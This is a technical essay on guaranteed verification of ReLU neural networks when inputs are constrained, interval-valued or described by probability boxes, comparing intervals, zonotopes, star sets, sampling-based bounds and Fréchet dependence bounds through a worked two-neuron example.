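# Guaranteed neural network verification when the inputs are constrained, interval-valued or only partly known

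## Networks, guarantees and kinds of input uncertainty

Neural network verification proves statements about the outputs of a trained neural network. A typical statement is that for every input in a set X, the output lies in a set Y. Testing cannot establish this when X contains infinitely many points, as it usually does, because the network may still fail at untested points. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020) surveys methods that cover all of X by enclosing every reachable output, by optimization, or by searching for a counterexample.

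Much of this work takes X to be a small box around one point and treats every point in the box alike. Engineers often know more about real inputs than a box can express, but not enough to specify a probability distribution. For example, they may know that two measurements never differ by much, that a sensor has an offset of unknown size, or that some noise is Gaussian with an unknown mean. A verifier that ignores this knowledge gives less precise answers than it could, but its answers become unreliable if it fills the gaps with guesses.

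### The network and the property

A feedforward network passes a vector through a sequence of layers, where layer k computes x_{k+1} = σ(A_k x_k + b_k). The matrix A_k holds the weights, the vector b_k holds the biases, and σ is a simple nonlinear function called the activation. In a rectified linear unit (ReLU) network, σ is max(0, x), applied to each component. The last layer often omits σ. Over any set of inputs for which the same neurons are positive, the network is a single affine map. But n neurons allow up to 2^n patterns of positive and zero, so checking every pattern quickly becomes impractical as n grows.

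In *Probabilistic verification of neural networks*, Goubault, Putot and Pifarré-Esquerda use an example small enough to follow by hand. The inputs are x₁ in [−2, 2] and x₂ in [−1, 1]. The hidden layer computes h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂), and the outputs are y₁ = h₁ − h₂ and y₂ = h₁ + h₂. For instance, the input (1, 0.5) gives hidden values (0.5, 1.5) and outputs (−1, 2).

A linear output property is a list of linear inequalities on the output, written Hy ≤ w, with one row of the matrix H for each inequality. For example, if the outputs to avoid are those with y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≥ 2, the second inequality becomes −y₂ ≤ −2, so H has the rows (1, 0) and (0, −1), and w is (−2, −2). The output y₁ can reach −2 only if x₂ = 1 and x₁ is at least 1, which is a segment on the edge of the input rectangle. So the network can produce a bad output. But if the two inputs vary uniformly and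 independently over their ranges, the probability of landing on that segment is zero. Qualitative verification determines only whether a bad output is possible. Quantitative verification bounds the probability that the property holds, which is more informative here than knowing only that a bad output can occur.

Liu and colleagues call a verifier sound if the property holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. A complete verifier must also never answer "unknown", and every violation it reports must be real. In practice, a complete method determines whether the property holds if given enough time, which may be very long. For a method that outputs numbers, soundness means that the bounds always contain the true answer, though they may be loose.

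Interval arithmetic, which replaces each number by a range, shows how a method can be sound without being complete. On the small network it gives [0, 3] for both h₁ and h₂, and therefore [−3, 3] for y₁, whose true range is [−2, 2]. The excess comes from pairing h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 3, although h₂ reaches 3 only at the input (2, 1), where h₁ equals 1. A verifier that uses these intervals has to return "unknown" when checking whether y₁ always stays above −2.5, although the correct result is yes.

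A proof that a verification method is sound does not automatically apply to the program that implements it, because computer arithmetic can be inexact. Floating-point numbers cannot represent even 0.1 exactly, and Tsao and Talbot (2026) warn in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that the resulting rounding errors can make a verifier unreliable.

### Random inputs

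A random variable X is a quantity whose value depends on chance. Its cumulative distribution function (CDF), F(x) = P(X ≤ x), gives the probability that X is at most x. For x₁ uniform on [−2, 2], F(0) is 1/2 and F(1) is 3/4. A random vector has a joint CDF, which gives the probability that every component is at most its own threshold. The components are independent if the joint CDF is the product of the individual CDFs.

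Individual CDFs do not determine the joint CDF. Let x₁ be uniform on [−2, 2] and x₂ uniform on [−1, 1]. If they are independent, both are at most zero with probability 1/4. If x₂ always equals x₁/2, that probability rises to 1/2, and if x₂ always equals −x₁/2, it falls to zero. Each variable has the same CDF in all three cases, so a verifier that assumes independence relies on information that the individual CDFs do not provide.

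### Chance and ignorance

Risk analysts distinguish aleatory from epistemic uncertainty. Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues (2003), in *Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures*, describe aleatory uncertainty as variability over time, across space or among components. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, whether from ignorance, coarse measurement or missing data. Further study can, at least in principle, reduce epistemic uncertainty, but it can only improve the description of variability. Roy and Balch (2012), in *A Holistic Approach to Uncertainty Quantification with Application to Supersonic Nozzle Thrust*, give the example of a factory that makes parts nominally half a metre long. Measuring more parts shows the engineers how the lengths are distributed but does not reduce the variation between parts.

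A sensor reading can have both forms of uncertainty at once. Goubault and colleagues write the reading as V + ε, where V lies somewhere in an interval [a, b] and ε is random noise. Suppose V lies in [10, 12], the noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5, and an alarm sounds when the reading exceeds 13. If V is 12, the alarm sounds with probability 2.3%. If V is 10, the probability is about one in a billion. Because V is known only to lie in the interval, the alarm probability is known only to lie between these two figures.

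Treating V as uniform on [10, 12] gives a single number, about 0.2%. This is less than a tenth of the worst case, but only because of the assumption that V is uniform. Ferson makes the same point in lecture slides with a sum. If we know only that A lies in [2, 4] and B in [3, 5], we can conclude only that A + B lies in [5, 9]. If we also assume that A and B are uniform and independent, the sum falls between 6 and 8 three times out of four.

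Roy and Balch write that "an interval has no traditional probabilistic equivalent", and they show the effect of replacing one with a uniform distribution in a simulation of a rocket-type nozzle. The nozzle had to deliver at least 2,600 newtons of thrust with 95% confidence. They modelled the supply pressure as random, but for the effective exit radius they had only a range, 0.016 to 0.020 metres. When they assumed a uniform distribution for the radius, the thrust reached with 95% confidence was 2,688.8 newtons. When they kept the radius as an interval, it could be as low as 2,647.6 newtons. The nozzle met its requirement either way, but assuming a uniform distribution made the result too optimistic.

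An interval bounds an unknown value but does not specify whether that value is fixed or varies with other inputs. Roy and Balch take X uniform on [0, 1], a value Y known only to lie in [0, 1], and the function Z = (X + Y − 1)². If Y is constant, or at least independent of X, the probability that Z is at most 0.04 lies between 0.2 and 0.4. If Y may depend on X in some unknown way, the probability can be anything from 0 to 1, because Y might always equal 1 − X, which makes Z zero, or always differ from 1 − X by more than 0.2, which keeps Z above 0.04. The sensor's calibration error fits the first case if it is fixed, but may not if it drifts with temperature and temperature also affects the noise.

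Whether uncertainty counts as chance or ignorance depends on the model the analyst chooses. A coin toss counts as random, but *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) points out that someone who knew the coin's full physical state could predict the result better than chance. The uncertainty would then count as epistemic. This distinction matters less for verification, which requires only specifying which quantities have a probability distribution and which have only bounds.

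Readers from machine learning will know "epistemic" in a different sense. In *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026), for instance, it refers to uncertainty about the model, its parameters or its domain of validity, such as whether another training run or more data would have produced different weights. The verification methods in the following sections treat the weights as known exactly, so the network is a fixed function and all the uncertainty, both aleatory and epistemic, is in its inputs. Their guarantees hold for that function even if it is a poor model of the world.

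### Three richer descriptions of the input

Linear constraints can describe how input values are related. For example, two thermometers in the same tank may each read anywhere between 0 and 100 degrees, yet never differ by more than 2. A box allows one to read 0 and the other 100, but the constraints t₁ − t₂ ≤ 2 and t₂ − t₁ ≤ 2 rule out such pairs. In general, linear constraints take the form Cx ≤ d and define a polytope, a region with flat sides. In the small network above, the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 removes every input that leads to a bad output, since those inputs all have x₁ + x₂ of at least 2. A verifier that can use this constraint can prove the network safe. No sound verifier could do so for the original box, because it contains those inputs.

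Intervals contain less information, giving only a lower and an upper limit for each value. As Denœux (2026) explains in *Uncertainty modelling in AI and engineering*, a set cannot express degrees of doubt, because each value is either possible or impossible. Results based on intervals may therefore be too cautious to be useful. If an analyst narrows an interval to the values that seem reasonable, the result is narrower too, but the guarantee no longer covers the excluded values.

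An input's distribution may be known only within bounds, a case between a bare interval and a known distribution. In one version of their example, Goubault and colleagues use Gaussian inputs and let the mean of the second input be any number from 0 to 1. Each mean gives a different CDF, and the verifier's answer has to be right for all of them. The sensor with a fixed offset is another such case, since adding Gaussian noise to an unknown constant gives a Gaussian with an unknown mean. A lower and an upper CDF that enclose all the candidates form a probability box, or p-box. Ferson and colleagues note that a plain interval and a single precise distribution are both special cases of a p-box, and that the two bounds coincide for a precise distribution. Goubault and colleagues combine such bounds with linear constraints in what they call a constrained probabilistic input set.

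### Guaranteed bounds and statistical confidence

If a sound verifier reports that a network fails with probability at most 0.01, that bound is a theorem about the network and the stated inputs. The bound is certain even though the failures are random. A sampling-based method might instead test a few hundred random inputs, find no failures, and report the same bound with 99% confidence. This adds a second probability, because the sample may be misleading about one time in a hundred. For this reason, *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) excludes sampling-based methods from those that give guaranteed bounds.

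*Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) introduces PT-LiRPA, which builds on a family of sound verifiers that enclose each ReLU between two straight lines. To place the lines, these verifiers compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every value that can enter the ReLU, but is often much too wide. PT-LiRPA instead draws random points from the input box, runs them through the network, and uses the smallest and largest values it observes. This sampled range can be too narrow but never too wide, so any error could lead the verifier to declare an unsafe network safe.

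If one end of the range is estimated from n uniform samples, it holds on at least a fraction R of the input box with probability at least 1 − Rⁿ. With R = 0.999 and a confidence of 99%, this requires 4,603 samples. More are needed if the claim has to hold for all neurons together. For a network with four hidden neurons, Marzari and colleagues' formula for that case requires roughly 24,000 samples per neuron. Their worked example has a network of this size but uses 10,000, so the 99% they state for it does not follow from the formula.

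The example still shows why the method is attractive. The network has two inputs and a true output range of [−33, 18.89]. Plain interval arithmetic gives [−56, 32]. CROWN, a well-known sound verifier, gives [−42, 24.3], and adding the sampled ranges to CROWN narrows this to [−34.4, 24.23]. CROWN alone therefore cannot establish whether the output stays above −40, while the sampled version indicates that it does, which happens to be correct.

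The basic guarantee is only that the computed bound holds, with the chosen confidence, on at least a fraction R of the input box. An R of 0.999 leaves up to a thousandth of the box uncovered. That may be acceptable if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker can search for inputs in the uncovered part that break the bound. Marzari and colleagues therefore offer a stronger version, which widens each sampled range by a correction computed from the gaps between the most extreme samples. With m neurons, the resulting bound holds for any input in the box with probability at least 1 − 2mp, where p is an error rate that the user picks. A network of 1,000 neurons needs p = 0.000005 for an overall probability of 99%. The correction comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of largest and smallest observations. It relies on an assumption about how the neuron's values thin out near their limits,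 and on an estimate of that thinning from the same samples.

Sampling can also be used to check guaranteed methods. Chwiałkowski, Goubault and Putot (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks with Sampling-Based Probability Box Propagation*, send samples from a p-box through a ReLU network and prove error bounds that depend on how densely the samples cover the p-box. They use the results partly to estimate how much of the width of a guaranteed answer comes from uncertainty about the input and how much from the looseness of the method.

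## Verifiers built for bounded perturbations

The most developed guaranteed methods answer a yes-or-no question: can any input within given ranges make the network violate a required property? Typically, the input is an image in which each pixel's value may change slightly. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the latest round of an annual competition that tests such tools on shared problems. This round had 13 tools and 3,618 problems. A tool earns ten points for proving a property or finding a real counterexample, earns nothing for answering "unknown" or bounding a probability, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer.

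The competition's file format, VNN-LIB, was also better suited to boxes. According to Ladner and colleagues, version 1.0 could not express linear arithmetic constraints, such as a rule that two inputs never differ by more than 2. Version 2.0, released in 2026, added support for these constraints, but every benchmark in the main track was still available in the old format, so none can have depended on them.

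### Boxes and zonotopes

Interval analysis starts from the input ranges and computes a range for each neuron, one layer at a time. In an affine layer, a neuron reaches its smallest value when every input with a positive weight is at the low end of its range and every input with a negative weight is at the high end. The opposite choice gives the largest value. A ReLU turns a range [l, u] into [max(0, l), max(0, u)]. The whole pass takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

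The resulting ranges are sound but often wide, because a range doesn't record which inputs it was computed from. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025) give an example in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*. If x lies in [−1, 1], interval arithmetic puts x − x in [−2, 2], although x − x is always 0.

The same problem occurs with the small network from the previous section, which is the running example in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024). For inputs in [−2, 2] × [−1, 1], the interval bounds are [−3, 3] for y₁, as before, and [0, 6] for y₂. Some of the bad outputs (y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≥ 2) lie within these bounds, so the verifier must return "unknown".

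A zonotope represents each quantity as a centre plus multiples of noise symbols ε₁, ε₂, …, each ranging from −1 to 1. Quantities share these symbols, so the zonotope preserves information about how they are related, and identical terms cancel, making x − x equal to 0. In the small network, x₁ = 2ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂. Affine layers need no approximation, so the two values that enter the ReLUs are x₁ − x₂ = 2ε₁ − ε₂ and x₁ + x₂ = 2ε₁ + ε₂. The range of such an expression extends on either side of its centre by the sum of the absolute values of its coefficients, which gives [−3, 3] for both.

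A ReLU needs no approximation if its input range [l, u] lies entirely on one side of zero, since its output is then either the input itself or zero. If l < 0 < u, the graph of the ReLU has a bend, which no single affine expression can follow. The verifier encloses the graph between two parallel lines of slope λ = u/(u − l). The lower line passes through the origin and the upper one through the points (l, 0) and (u, u). For an input z, the output becomes

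h = λz + μ + με_new, where μ = −ul / (2(u − l)).

The new noise symbol ε_new covers the gap between the lines. In the small network l = −3 and u = 3 for both neurons, so λ = 0.5 and μ = 0.75, and the hidden values are

h₁ = 0.75 + ε₁ − 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₃

h₂ = 0.75 + ε₁ + 0.5ε₂ + 0.75ε₄.

Subtracting and adding them gives the outputs:

y₁ = −ε₂ + 0.75ε₃ − 0.75ε₄

y₂ = 1.5 + 2ε₁ + 0.75ε₃ + 0.75ε₄.

The range of y₁ is now [−2.5, 2.5], which is tighter than before because ε₁ has cancelled. The range of y₂ is [−2, 5], with a better upper end than the interval result but a worse lower end. As a sum of two ReLU outputs, y₂ cannot be negative, but the lower line runs below zero wherever z is negative. PyRAT, the verifier that Lemesle and colleagues describe, always runs interval analysis alongside its other methods and intersects the results, which would give [0, 5] here. Some bad outputs still lie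 within these bounds, so the answer is still "unknown".

### Star sets and constrained zonotopes

Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, so a zonotope cannot describe a box with one corner cut off. Linear constraints on the inputs produce exactly such shapes. A star set allows them. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define it as the set of all points

x = c + α₁v₁ + … + α_m v_m, where Pα ≤ q.

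The vectors v in a star set correspond to a zonotope's generators, and the variables α can be constrained by any list of linear inequalities. If the only inequalities are −1 ≤ α_i ≤ 1, the star set is a zonotope. A constrained zonotope has noise symbols in [−1, 1] and additional linear constraints, and it can describe the same shapes as a bounded star set. An affine layer changes c and the vectors v but not the constraints.

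When a ReLU's input z can have either sign, a star-set verifier can handle it exactly or approximately. The exact method splits the star set at z = 0. The part with z ≥ 0 passes through unchanged, and the part with z ≤ 0 has that coordinate set to zero, so n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ sets. The approximate method keeps a single set. As described in *Verification of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using ImageStars* (2020), it adds one new variable h per neuron and confines it to the triangle defined by h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and h on or below the line from (l, 0) to (u, u), where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on z. This triangle has half the area of the strip between parallel lines that a zonotope uses.

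*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports that on ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, the exact star method was on average almost 19 times faster than Reluplex, an older complete verifier, and the approximate star method was about 118 times faster. But the exponential growth remains, and Tumlin and colleagues still describe exact analysis as potentially intractable for large networks.

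### What tight bounds cost

The triangle depends on the bounds l and u, and with constraints on the inputs, these can no longer be computed just by adding up coefficients. Finding their exact values takes two linear programs per neuron, a minimization for l and a maximization for u.

In the small network, adding the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 removes every input that leads to a bad output. A linear program finds that the second neuron's input is at most 1.5. With that limit in the neuron's triangle, the star set gives y₁ ≥ −1.5, which proves the network safe. If the verifier instead estimates the limit from the ranges of x₁ and x₂ alone, it gets 3, and the triangle is larger. The star set still contains the constraint, but it now gives only y₁ ≥ −2.25, which is too weak to prove safety, so the answer is "unknown" again.

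Tool builders have tried several ways to reduce the number of linear programs a verifier must solve. The first version of the NNV tool, described in *NNV* (2020), makes quick estimates from the ranges of the free variables. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) describes a later option in the same tool, which solves linear programs for only some of the neurons and accepts a looser enclosure for the rest.

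PyRAT avoids the solver. Lemesle and colleagues argue that solvers scale badly and that rounding often makes them unsound. Their method gives each constraint a weight w ≥ 0 and adds the weighted slack to the quantity it bounds. In the example, this gives x₁ + x₂ an upper bound of 3|1 − w| + 1.5w. The bound is 3 when w = 0, which ignores the constraint, 2.25 when w = 0.5, and 1.5, the exact maximum, when w = 1. Any non-negative weight gives a valid bound, so the search for a good weight can stop early without losing the guarantee.

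*Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2025) directly tests how much exactness helps in practice. Its verifier uses branch and bound, which splits a problem into smaller subproblems whenever the answer is "unknown". Before splitting further, it works backwards from the bad outputs to discard inputs that cannot produce them. In the small network, y₁ ≤ −2 requires ε₂ ≥ 0.5, because ε₃ and ε₄ together can lower y₁ by at most 1.5. Likewise, y₂ ≥ 2 requires ε₁ ≥ −0.5. Any bad input must therefore have x₂ ≥ 0.5 and x₁ ≥ −1, so a single pass discards 81% of the box.

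Each pass produces linear constraints, so the remaining inputs form a constrained zonotope, whose bounds the verifier needs. Koller and colleagues compared exact bounds from linear programs with a faster approximation that considers one constraint and one variable at a time and lets all other variables take their most favourable values. They used 45 ACAS Xu problems and turned off the time limit, because the verifier could not finish any of them in time with exact bounds. Both versions proved all 45, taking 823.3 seconds on average with exact bounds and 1.0 second with the approximation. Exact bounds hardly reduced the average number of subproblems, from 277.6 to 277.0.

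Exact bounds therefore seem to be a waste of time for constraints that the verifier derives itself, but it is less clear whether the same is true of constraints that describe the real inputs. The earlier constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5, for example, cuts off a corner of the box without shortening any side. x₁ can still reach 2 when x₂ is −1, and x₂ can still reach 1 when x₁ is −2, so the quick approximation leaves both ranges unchanged. Splitting the box would eventually help (for x₁ in [1, 2] and x₂ in [0, 1], the same approximation gives x₁ ≤ 1.5 and x₂ ≤ 0.5), but a network with many inputs may need very many splits.

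Lemesle and colleagues compared several combinations of set and splitting strategy on 186 ACAS Xu properties, with a limit of 116 seconds for each:

| Method | Proved | Violated | Undecided | Total time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes | 4 | 13 | 169 | 27 |
| Constrained zonotopes | 42 | 13 | 131 | 137 |
| Zonotopes, splitting the inputs | 133 | 45 | 8 | 3,377 |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting the inputs | 138 | 47 | 1 | 2,921 |
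| Constrained zonotopes, splitting the ReLUs | 83 | 42 | 61 | 11,022 |

Constraints make a single pass far more precise, but most of the progress comes from splitting. Splitting the inputs works well here because there are only five. On an image classifier with 3,072 inputs, constrained zonotopes proved 8 of 100 properties in one pass. Splitting the inputs didn't prove any more, but splitting the ReLUs raised the total to 32.

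### The small network solved exactly

With only two hidden neurons, the exact method is short enough to do by hand. Each neuron's input is either positive or negative, which gives four cases:

| x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ | Output (y₁, y₂) | Lowest y₁ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ≥ 0 | ≥ 0 | (−2x₂, 2x₁) | −2, where x₂ = 1 and x₁ ≥ 1 |
| ≥ 0 | ≤ 0 | (x₁ − x₂, x₁ − x₂) | 0 |
| ≤ 0 | ≥ 0 | (−x₁ − x₂, x₁ + x₂) | −2, at (1, 1) |
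| ≤ 0 | ≤ 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |

The possible outputs fill a pentagon with corners (0, 0), (2, 2), (2, 4), (−2, 4) and (−2, 2). The bad region touches the pentagon along the edge where y₁ = −2. Only inputs on the segment from the previous section (x₂ = 1, x₁ ≥ 1) produce outputs on that edge.

A complete verifier therefore reports a violation and can return (1, 1) as the counterexample, since this input gives exactly (−2, 2). Because the violation is real, no improvement to the zonotopes or the triangles could have turned "unknown" into "safe" on the original box.

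As before, the probability of a violation is 0 for uniform, independent inputs, but it is 1 if the input is always (1, 1). Both distributions fit in the box, so a verifier that receives only the box has to return the same result for both.

### What the answer leaves out

"Violated" can describe very different risks. With the same uniform, independent inputs and the same condition y₂ ≥ 2, the probability of a bad output is 0 when the limit is y₁ ≤ −2, about 0.6% when it is y₁ ≤ −1.9, and 6.25% when it is y₁ ≤ −1. A complete verifier reports a violation in all three cases. Changing the limit from −2 to −2.00001 changes the correct answer to "safe", although the probability was already 0 at −2.

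Ladner and colleagues explain that such borderline cases caused trouble in earlier competitions, where a tolerance for rounding errors could make two contradictory answers both count as correct. In 2026 a counterexample had to satisfy the input constraints exactly. A tool still got full points if its counterexample's output missed the bad region by no more than 0.0001, but the organisers did not use that result to penalise tools that had proved the property. With the limit at −2.00001, (1, 1) would be a counterexample within this tolerance.

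A box also omits the shape of the input distribution. In the version with y₁ ≤ −1 and y₂ ≥ 2, a bad output requires x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.5, apart from cases with probability zero. The probability of a bad output is 6.25% if the inputs are uniformly distributed, but about 0.4% if they follow independent Gaussians centred on zero, with standard deviations of 2/3 and 1/3, cut off at the edges of the box. The verifier gives the same answer in both cases because the box is the same, although an engineer might accept one probability and reject the other.

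No finite box contains every possible value of an unbounded input such as Gaussian noise. Without the cut-off, the two Gaussians in the last example fall outside the box about 0.54% of the time. If a verifier proves a property for the whole box, the property therefore fails with probability at most 0.54%. That figure may be too high for a safety case, but enlarging the box to lower it makes the property harder to prove. Doubling both ranges leaves out only about four inputs in a billion, but it also lets y₁ fall to −4. The verifier would then report a violation of a property such as y₁ > −2.5, which holds everywhere in the original box, because of inputs that almost never occur.

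One remedy is to give the verifier a probability distribution along with the box, as ProbStar does by attaching a truncated Gaussian to a star set. This works if the distribution is known, but a guessed distribution can understate the risk, as it did for the sensor in the previous section. If the centre of the Gaussian for x₂ could be anywhere from 0 to 1, with everything else as before, the probability of a bad output is between 0.4% and 5.7%. An analyst who assumes a centre of 0.5 gets 3.0%, about half the worst case.

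### When the worst case is the right question

However, probabilities under normal conditions are irrelevant if an adversary chooses the input. Random testing of the small network would almost surely never hit the bad segment, but an attacker who can compute gradients would find it quickly. Starting from (1.5, 0), the attacker only has to raise x₂ to 1, because y₁ equals −2x₂ there. Several tools in the 2026 competition look for counterexamples with gradient-based attacks before they attempt a proof.

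Malware classifiers face such an adversary, and Tumlin and colleagues include a benchmark for them. The attacker changes parts of a file that do not affect what it does, for instance by appending harmless bytes, until the classifier lets it through. The attacker needs only one version that works, however rarely it would arise by chance. A yes-or-no answer over all permitted changes is therefore right for this problem, although a box may still be the wrong set if those changes depend on one another.

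A proof over a box is also stronger than any probabilistic result. If no input in the box leads to a bad output, the probability of a bad output is zero for every distribution on that box, however the inputs depend on each other. Knowing the distribution therefore adds nothing for a property the verifier has proved. It is useful when the verifier reports a violation or cannot decide, and the inputs come from sensor noise or ordinary variation rather than from an adversary.

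## Input sets defined by constraints and bounds on the distribution

ProbStar combines linear constraints with a probability distribution, but the user has to know that distribution exactly. Goubault and Putot drop that requirement. Their constrained probabilistic input set is

S = {X : CX ≤ d, and L(x) ≤ P(X ≤ x) ≤ U(x) for all x}.

The set S consists of random vectors X, each with one component per network input. P(X ≤ x) is the joint CDF of X, and the fixed joint CDFs L and U bound it from below and above. The constraint CX ≤ d must hold with probability 1.

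Goubault and Putot pose two problems about a ReLU network f and such a set S. The first, probability bounds analysis, is to compute an output set of the same kind that contains f(X) for every X in S. The second, quantitative property verification, is to bound P(Hy ≤ w), where y = f(X). Each X in S gives its own probability, so the exact answer is the range from the smallest to the largest of these probabilities, and a sound method has to enclose all of it.

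### Probability boxes

For a single input, the two bounding CDFs form a p-box. Suppose an input is Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and a mean between 0 and 1. The probability that it is at most 0 is 0.5 if the mean is 0 and 0.159 if the mean is 1, so at x = 0 the p-box runs from 0.159 to 0.5. The two curves also bound the percentiles. The median lies between 0 and 1, and the 95th percentile between 1.645 and 2.645.

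Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues trace the idea of bounding a distribution to Chebyshev and Markov in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling, Dempster-Shafer theory, and probability bounds analysis* (2004). Chebyshev derived bounds from a variable's mean and variance in 1874, and Markov derived them from the mean alone, for positive variables, in 1886. Williamson and Downs made the idea practical in 1990 by describing how to add, subtract, multiply and divide random variables when only bounds on their CDFs are available. Their algorithms replace each smooth bound with a staircase, placed so that the result still contains every possible distribution. Ferson and colleagues called these pairs of bounds probability boxes, and their 2003 report collected methods for building them from data, theory or expert judgement. Goubault and Putot cite this report and Williamson and Downs's work for their definition.

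For a precisely known distribution, L and U coincide. In the Gaussian example, L is U shifted one unit to the right. If an engineer knows only that a value lies in [a, b], U jumps from 0 to 1 at a, and L jumps from 0 to 1 at b. Every distribution on [a, b] fits between these steps, including one that always gives the value a.

When the standard deviation is uncertain, neither bound comes from a single Gaussian. In one version of their running example, Goubault and Putot give x₁ a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation between 0.5 and 0.66. All the possible CDFs cross at 0, so the p-box has no width there. The narrowest Gaussian gives the upper bound above 0, and the widest gives it below 0. The probability that x₁ is at most 1 is between 93.5% and 97.7%.

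Ferson and colleagues also consider a uniform variable whose minimum lies in [1, 4] and whose maximum lies in [3, 6]. A simulation that drew both endpoints at random would sometimes produce a minimum above the maximum. The p-box avoids this because its bounds are the CDFs of the uniform distributions on [1, 3] and [4, 6].

With several inputs and no information except their ranges, U jumps to 1 at the lowest corner of the box and L jumps to 1 at the highest. Quantitative verification then reduces to ordinary yes-or-no verification. S now contains inputs that always take one fixed value, so the exact range for P(Hy ≤ w) is 1 if the property holds at every permitted point, 0 if it holds at none, and [0, 1] otherwise. For the small network and its original bad outputs (y₁ ≤ −2 and y₂ ≥ 2), the exact range is [0, 1], and the constraint x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.5 reduces the probability of a bad output to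 0. Chwiałkowski and colleagues credit the p-box approach with unifying set-based and probabilistic information in this sense.

### Unwanted distributions inside the bounds

A p-box built from Gaussians also contains distributions that are not Gaussian. In the earlier example, where the input has standard deviation 1 and a mean between 0 and 1, every Gaussian gives a probability between 34.1% and 38.3% that the input falls between 0 and 1. The p-box allows any probability from 0 to 68.3%. A probability of 0 results from splitting the bell curve with mean 0 at its peak and moving the right half one unit to the right. The resulting CDF stays at 0.5 from 0 to 1, which is within the bounds.

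The loss from using a p-box depends on the question. For a single threshold, such as the probability that the input is at most 0, the p-box gives exactly the same range as the Gaussians. Ferson and colleagues call such bounds best possible, because no tighter pair of curves would enclose all the candidates. In the earlier example, a bad output of the small network requires x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 0.5, which is one threshold per input. Replacing the Gaussians with their p-boxes therefore leaves the range of 0.4% to 5.7% unchanged, provided the inputs are still independent.

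But a threshold on a network's output can correspond to a band of inputs. If x₁ is fixed at 0, the output y₂ of the small network equals |x₂|, so y₂ ≤ 0.5 means that x₂ lies between −0.5 and 0.5. A verifier that works from the p-box then has to allow for all the non-Gaussian distributions in it, so even an exact calculation would give wider bounds than the engineer's knowledge justifies.

A p-box also does not record whether an unknown quantity, such as V in the sensor reading V + ε, stays fixed. If V is in [10, 12], the outer curves are the CDFs of the reading with V fixed at 10 and at 12, and the CDF stays between them even if V varies with the noise. Ferson and colleagues observe in their 2004 report that when an analyst combines two quantities and knows only an interval for one, the dependence between them usually stops mattering. This is convenient for a single reading, but over many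 readings a fixed offset behaves differently from a drifting one, and the p-box is the same for both.

The guarantee also depends on the bounds being right. According to Ferson and colleagues, when people estimate a range that should contain the true value 98% of the time, it misses 20 to 45% of the time. Experts are overconfident too. If the bounds on a Gaussian's mean are instead a confidence interval computed from data, the resulting p-box is a statistical statement, and Ferson and colleagues wrote in 2003 that nobody had worked out its exact meaning. A sound verifier can still prove its result for every distribution in the p-box, but it cannot prove that the p-box contains the real distribution.

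### From single inputs to joint bounds

The definition of S bounds the joint CDF, whereas an engineer is more likely to have a separate p-box for each input. Statisticians call the distribution of one component on its own its marginal. The marginals alone still limit the joint distribution, through inequalities named after Maurice Fréchet. If event A has probability a and event B has probability b, then

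max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(a, b).

The upper bound holds because A and B cannot both happen more often than either one does. The lower bound holds because the probability that at least one of them happens, a + b − P(A and B), cannot exceed 1. Ferson and colleagues note that George Boole already had these bounds in 1854. Fréchet proved in 1935 that they are the best possible without information about how A and B depend on each other.

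For n events, the lower bound becomes the sum of the probabilities minus (n − 1), or 0 if that is negative. The upper bound is still the smallest probability, so it need not fall as events are added. For example, if five inputs each have a 50% chance of being below their median, the probability that all five are below their medians is about 3% when they are independent, but can be anywhere from 0 to 50% when independence is not assumed.

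Knowing the direction of the dependence tightens one of the bounds. The product ab replaces the lower bound if the events are at least as likely to occur together as independent events would be, and the upper bound if they are at most as likely.

For two p-boxes with bounds L₁, U₁ and L₂, U₂, the same inequalities imply that the joint CDF at (x₁, x₂) lies between max(0, L₁(x₁) + L₂(x₂) − 1) and min(U₁(x₁), U₂(x₂)).

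With three or more inputs, the definition of S needs a small repair before it can express unknown dependence. For three uniform inputs on [0, 1], the lower Fréchet bound is max(0, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). If this were the CDF of a real random vector, the probability that all three components exceed 1/2 would be

1 − 3 × 1/2 + 3 × 0 − 0 = −1/2.

The bound is valid, but it is not a CDF, and Goubault and Putot's definition requires L to be one. Their later work with Pifarré-Esquerda removes this problem by allowing a wider class of functions as bounds on dependence.

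Independence is harder to express. Suppose two switches are each off with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. If they are independent, the probability that both are off is between 0.16 and 0.36, and the same range applies to both being on. If we keep these products as bounds on the joint CDF without assuming independence, each switch could be off with probability 0.4 and both off with probability 0.36, which is within the bounds. Both would then be on with probability 1 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56, which is above the 0.36 maximum under independence. Bounds on a joint CDF enforce independence only if the lower and upper bounds are equal, so with imprecise marginals, independence has to be a separate assumption.

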